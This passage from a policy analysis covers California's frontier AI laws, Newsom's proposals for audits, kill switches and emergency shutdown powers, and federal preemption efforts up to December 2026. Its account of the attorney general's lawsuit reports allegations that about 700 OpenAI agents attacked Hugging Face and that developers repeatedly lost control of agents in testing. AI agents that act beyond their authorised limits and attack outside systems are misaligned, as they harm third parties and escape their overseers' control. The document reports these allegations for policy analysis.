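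DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download, is harder for California to regulate. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in 2025 that its latest models fell below SB 53's computing threshold, even though federal testing had found them much easier to hijack than similar American models. Even if a future model passed the threshold, the attorney general would have little power to seize property or conduct searches in Hangzhou, where the company is based, and Californians could keep using copies that DeepSeek doesn't control.

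Having the companies in the state matters most when officials want to inspect them. Inspectors can visit a laboratory in San Francisco, and a state court can easily order its managers to hand over records. But a company can move a laboratory and still sell to Californians, so the state can lose its power to inspect more easily than its power to regulate sales.

Other states have adopted similar rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues write in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 has already inspired frameworks in New York and Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, groups the three states' laws together in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) because all use transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But New York's legislature had passed its bill, the RAISE Act, before Newsom signed SB 53. California's law can explain some of the changes Governor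 Kathy Hochul later negotiated to that bill, but not the idea behind it.

Existing industry practice could also explain the similarity. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, CSIS, a Washington policy institute, finds that the same four measures, including a safety framework, recur in American and foreign legislation. It also finds that stricter state proposals have failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had safety frameworks before SB 53.

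Much of what has spread is the companies' own practice, although under SB 53 a company can now be fined for ignoring its framework. This is weaker than the California effect in cars, where the state made manufacturers build something they would not otherwise have built. A rule that frontier developers dislike would be a better test of California's influence, and the state began to consider several in 2026.

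### Audits, shutdown powers and a lawsuit

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which brought back outside review in a voluntary form. The state will certify independent verification organisations, expert bodies that examine AI models for safety risks. If someone sues a developer over harm, a court can treat such a review as relevant to liability but not conclusive, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). Another law, AB 1405, creates a mandatory register of AI auditors from 2029. Neither law requires developers to hire an outside reviewer.

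On 18 September Newsom went further. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), he gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for verification organisations. He also asked the agency for recommendations within two months on four possible changes to the law:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories
- having outsiders verify the companies' frameworks and risk assessments
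- requiring a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- widening incident reporting to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model

Newsom's order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

The recommendations that Newsom released on 18 November are stricter still. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to keep the ability to shut models down. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

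Such a cap would be purely a development duty. It could affect every user of a company's future models, and it would give developers a strong reason to move that research out of California.

None of this is law. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign such a bill.

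Mandatory audits would also need enough competent auditors. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, reported that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls. An obvious one is that an auditor who depends on a developer for access or fees has a reason to be lenient.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, without waiting for new powers, over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The complaint alleges that about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked the platform over two and a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California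 sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than frontier AI. Bonta wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. Civil penalties under the competition law are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so the orders could matter far more to the company.

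SB 53 may not have been much help, because nobody reported deaths or injuries from the attack and it is unclear whether the agents' conduct met the law's test for deception. Newsom's September order called for a definition covering "recently reported incidents", which suggests that his administration also saw a gap in the law. The state's strongest action against a frontier developer so far therefore relies on general law. Kohler anticipated something like this in 2025, when he wrote that ordinary state liability rules already gave developers a financial reason to prevent foreseeable harm.

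### Carnegie as adviser and observer

A small group at Carnegie California studies the state's AI policy, measures public opinion on AI, helps the state to consult the public and advises on the resulting policy. Klaus helped to write the 2025 report, and Newsom says that SB 53 built on its recommendations. Klaus, Kohler and Cuéllar also helped to write *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 guide to implementing the law. Carnegie California helps to develop Engaged California, the state's online deliberation programme, which first consulted people affected by the 2025 Los Angeles fires and took up AI in 2026. Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues have published a separate Carnegie California AI Survey.

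Three contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to organisations with a direct interest in SB 53. Cuéllar, an author, now works at Anthropic, which the law regulates. Michael Chen, another author, has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, a member of the paper's advisory group, is now at OpenAI. *Trust but Verify* discloses all three moves and describes the work as done before them.

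These ties give the writers detailed knowledge of how the law works, and they have written openly about its limits. Within weeks of the signing, Singer, a lead writer of the 2025 report, described the law's lack of audits and its high bar for incident reports. *Trust but Verify* also calls for stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

Carnegie California's writers are less independent when judging whether "trust but verify" was the right approach, since several of them helped design it. When they call SB 53 a "critical first step", they are partly judging their own advice. Winshell's reporting and the AEI comparison are useful checks because they come from people who had no part in writing the 2025 report. The best check would be to compare the number of incidents that companies reported under SB 53 with the number that came out in other ways, such as the 80 in Bonta's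 complaint. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries of the companies' reports every year from 2027.

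## What federal law lets a state do abroad and on AI

California's foreign agreements and AI laws can stand only as long as federal law allows them. The Constitution restricts a state's dealings with foreign governments, and courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily. Congress can also override state law on most subjects it can regulate. An act of Congress is by far the greatest threat to California's AI laws.

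### Agreements with foreign governments

The Constitution forbids states to make treaties and requires Congress's consent for any "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. Read literally, the consent requirement would cover almost any signed promise, but since 1893 the Supreme Court has applied it only to agreements that increase a state's power at the federal government's expense. California's MOUs create no legal duties, so they fall well outside the requirement.

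California's carbon market was a harder case. Companies in the state trade permits to emit greenhouse gases, and since 2014 they have also been able to use permits from Quebec. In 2019 the Trump administration sued to end this link. Federal district judge William Shubb ruled for the state twice in 2020, in *United States v. California*. In March he held that the agreement with Quebec was neither a treaty nor a compact that needed Congress's consent. It set up no joint authority with power over either government, and each side was free to leave, as Ontario had done in 2018. In July he rejected the claim that the link interfered with foreign policy, because the administration could not identify a clear federal policy that the link contradicted. The Biden administration dropped the appeal in 2021, so no higher court has reviewed the rulings.

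California lost when a clear federal policy did exist. A 1999 state law required insurers doing business in California to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their heirs make claims. President Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany to settle such claims through a foundation and voluntary negotiation. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the state law by five votes to four because it undercut the president's approach. The four dissenters would have upheld the law because the agreement with Germany did not expressly forbid state disclosure laws.

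*Garamendi* matters for AI because the insurance law, much like SB 53, required companies to disclose information as a condition of doing business in a large market. A future agreement between the United States and China on frontier AI could give companies a similar argument against California's rules, especially if it covered what developers must reveal about their models. Judging by the Quebec case, a general federal desire to lead the world in AI would give them a much weaker argument.

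### Laws that change what companies do elsewhere

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses, and companies have often argued that states may not control business conduct beyond their borders either.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) weakened that second argument considerably. Californian voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small spaces. California imports almost all its pork, so farmers in other states would bear most of the cost. The Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the producers' challenge, and all nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has practical effects in other states. So a law is not unconstitutional merely because it makes frontier developers change how they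 train models everywhere, provided it treats Californian and other developers alike.

Developers could still argue that a law's burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits. Courts can strike down a law on that ground, and six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep that test. Developers could also argue that a strict training rule would burden them more than the rule in *Ross* burdened pork producers, who can keep separate supplies for California, because training a separate model for the state would not be sensible. SB 53 should pass that test easily, because it mostly asks for documents that the leading companies already wrote. A cap on recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's administration recommended in November 2026, would be a closer case.

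Developers could also argue that a state is regulating conduct that has no connection to the state. The pork law applied to sales in California, but a rule based only on how much computing power a company used could in principle reach a laboratory in Texas with no Californian customers. Legislators can largely avoid this problem by applying the rule only to companies that do business in the state.

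### Why an executive order is not enough

Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption, because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can preempt state laws expressly. Courts also set aside a state law if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has regulated a field so fully as to exclude state law.

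In another dispute about pigs, *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk, because a federal law already controlled how slaughterhouses operate. Bullock (2026) cites the case in *Congress Should Do Something* to show that a state cannot escape preemption by rewriting a production rule as a sales rule. In *Ross*, by contrast, California could use its market to change pig farming because Congress had not taken over the subject.

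Unlike an act of Congress, a president's order cannot create a new rule that binds the states. It can direct federal officials to use powers they already have, such as bringing lawsuits. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not order state courts to carry out a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The justices treated agreements that settle claims with foreign countries, like the one in *Garamendi*, as a narrow exception. Federal agencies can preempt state law through regulations, but only where Congress has given them the authority.

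Congress cannot simply order states not to legislate, as the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. NCAA*, a 2018 case on sports betting. A valid preemption law has to regulate private companies or give them rights. This is one reason a bare ban on state AI laws would be legally riskier than a federal AI law that replaces them.

### The national security objection

In opposing SB 1047, OpenAI argued that the most serious risks of AI are national security matters, which belong to the federal government. Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank, a persistent critic of state AI laws, argues on economic grounds that AI is by nature interstate commerce, and warns that a patchwork of state rules would slow American developers while they compete with China. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that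 a federal AI law is worth having only if it preempts state rules.

The security argument has become stronger since 2024. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of its hacking abilities, which in practice meant withdrawing it from the public. No state has the intelligence agencies or the legal powers to judge such a threat properly. Bullock, who supports strong AI safety rules, thinks only the federal government can handle complex, high-stakes security work, and that it needs to start building the expertise now.

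But SB 53 had been in force for more than five months by then and did not stop the federal government from acting. A state law that requires companies to publish their safety plans can coexist with federal control of dangerous models. The case for a single rule is stronger where state and federal orders could conflict, for instance if California ordered a company to shut down a model that the armed forces were using.

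In *State AI Regulation Survived a Federal Ban. What Comes Next?* (2025), Kohler replies that states have shown "considerable self-restraint" because they compete for investment and want to attract AI companies. He also argues that Congress would have a more credible claim to primacy if it dealt seriously with public safety and security itself.

In 2025, the record mostly supported his point about restraint. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and Virginia's governor had vetoed a bill on AI discrimination. But competition for investment discourages some laws more than others. A company that leaves California must still follow the state's rules on what it sells there, so legislators have less reason to fear that such rules will drive it out. Newsom's administration now wants shutdown powers, which suggests that restraint may weaken as the risks become clearer.

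Kohler's point about Congress is a political argument, since Congress may preempt state laws whether or not it has earned the right. It is still persuasive, because risks grave enough to need one national rule should not be left without any rule, and removing the state laws without replacing them would leave the country with less protection.

After opposing SB 1047 in a letter, OpenAI asked Congress in March 2025 for relief from the 781 state AI bills it had counted. But that December it proposed a California ballot measure on companion chatbots, which *The Most Likely Outcomes of Trump's Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Bateman, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) cites as a mixed signal. These positions are consistent if OpenAI objects mainly to state rules on how it builds models and less to rules on particular uses.

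### What Congress did with earlier technologies

Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs programme published a history of such disputes, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). It finds that Congress has usually had one of three aims when preempting state law: to stop conflicting laws from breaking up a national industry, to restrain a state whose rules would spread to everyone else, or to use federal expertise. The table gives four of its cases.

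| Technology | What prompted Congress | What Congress did |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft that followed different flight rules | Created a federal aviation agency in 1958 and barred state rules on airline rates, routes and services in 1978 |
| Car emissions | Other states considered limits after California set the first ones | Overrode state rules in 1967 but let California seek a waiver |
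| Nutrition labels | Numerous states considered labelling bills in the late 1980s | Set tough national rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Genetically modified food | Vermont required labels, and about half the states had similar proposals | Replaced state rules with a much weaker federal standard in 2016 |

Differences between state laws did not usually justify preemption by themselves. The industry also had to be truly national, and the savings from uniform rules had to outweigh the benefits of local choice. Congress normally replaced the state rules with a federal one, and major laws tended to pass with bipartisan support. The best time to preempt was after conflicting state laws had begun to multiply but before they had become entrenched. Action against a single state was justified only if its rule was unusual, badly designed and likely to become the national standard in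 practice.

In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins, Kohler's colleagues at Carnegie, concluded that AI as a whole did not yet meet these conditions. States had passed 107 AI laws the year before, but most were narrow, such as bans on sexual deepfakes. Colorado's discrimination law was unusually broad, but other states had not copied it. They saw the strongest case for federal rules in model development, which they considered a truly national market. This is also the area where California has the most influence.

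Events since then have strengthened that case only a little. California, New York and Illinois now all regulate frontier developers, but their rules are similar. Illinois requires audits and California does not, which adds work for companies but still lets them comply with both laws. Colorado replaced its law with a milder one in May 2026. If California enacted emergency shutdown powers and limits on AI research, it would be a much better example of a state setting policy for the country, though Congress would still have to show that the rules were bad.

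Fu and Phillips-Robins also warn companies that federal regulation may not be lighter than state regulation. Critics say two national regulators, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration, slow innovation more than safety requires.

### From the moratorium to an executive order

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state and local AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. The ban spared general laws that did not single out AI and laws that encouraged its use, but offered almost nothing in place of the rules it removed. Republican senators made the ban a condition for receiving federal money, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it. Republican governors and the conservative House Freedom Caucus had opposed it. House Republicans later tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Law360's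 *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

President Trump then tried to act without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered most burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money. The order named only one state law, Colorado's. It also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to issue federal policies that might override state rules.

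Bateman and colleagues, also in the Technology and International Affairs programme, expected the order to do little without help from courts or Congress, but thought it might discourage Republican state legislators. Singer, one of the group, pointed out that SB 53 lets federal standards replace some of its incident reporting rules, so a federal reporting system could displace part of the law without a dispute. By June 2026, states were regulating AI more despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

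The order may have had more effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's law, and Colorado rewrote it before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Governor Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original, so the lawsuits were not the only reason for the rewrite. But even a lawsuit based on a weak legal theory can put pressure on a state whose leaders already doubt its law.

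The FTC then argued, in a proposed policy statement on 1 July 2026, that a law like Colorado's could be invalid where it conflicts with federal consumer protection rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Courts would decide that question, but a policy statement is a weak tool because it lacks the force of a regulation.

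### The freeze on rules for developers

The White House published a framework for legislation on 20 March 2026. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework also opposed state penalties for developers when other people misuse their models. But it would have let states keep their general child protection laws, their zoning powers over data centres and control of their own use of AI.

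Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. The draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting training goals, training, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce general laws.

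California has the most leverage through its rules on AI development, because they affect users far beyond the state. Under the draft, California could still have regulated how companies' chatbots treat Californians, but it would have lost most of its influence over the models offered to everyone else. Supporters of preemption see reducing that influence as its purpose.

In return, the draft would have given the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year and the power to license independent auditors. It would also have let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety frameworks. California's SB 53 sets none, and Bullock notes that xAI complies with it by publishing a brief, general framework, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. He calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI.

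Some of the draft's transparency rules came almost word for word from SB 53. Congress would therefore have adopted California's ideas nationwide and then stopped the state from improving on them. Bullock opposed the draft as written for this reason, fearing that Congress would lock in a modest 2026 framework just as more capable models created a need for stronger rules.

He also doubted that courts would uphold the line between development and use. Judges might look at what a law does in practice, so a child safety rule for chatbots could count as regulation of development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. The freeze would then have covered some laws that appear to regulate use.

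### The position in December 2026

In July Obernolte and Trahan moved the frontier AI parts of their draft into a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would bar new state obligations on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The summary names SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could choose to receive companies' reports and help enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

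This comes closer to the historical pattern, because it removes state rules only where it supplies federal ones. A state power to order a shutdown, or a state cap on recursive self-improvement, does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. But the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a dangerous model, and a company could argue that a separate California power obstructed that system. The attorney general's case against OpenAI looks safer, because it relies on general laws that the bill preserves.

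On 19 November Trahan proposed a further change, "floor preemption", under which federal rules would become a minimum and states could keep laws that protect people more. This would resemble the waiver that let California set stricter car standards, except that every state could use it. Federal rules might still override SB 53 where it is weaker, but California could go further. The text would have to specify who decides whether a state law is more protective. That judgment is difficult when a law is stricter than the federal rules on shutdowns but looser on audits.

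None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, but any bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. The president may find a floor hard to accept because it would leave in place the strict state laws his administration most wants to remove.

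There was also no sign by then of a Justice Department lawsuit against SB 53. The administration had instead turned to voluntary commitments, through an accord that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The White House expects minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not displace state law, and California can still require by statute what the companies have agreed to do.
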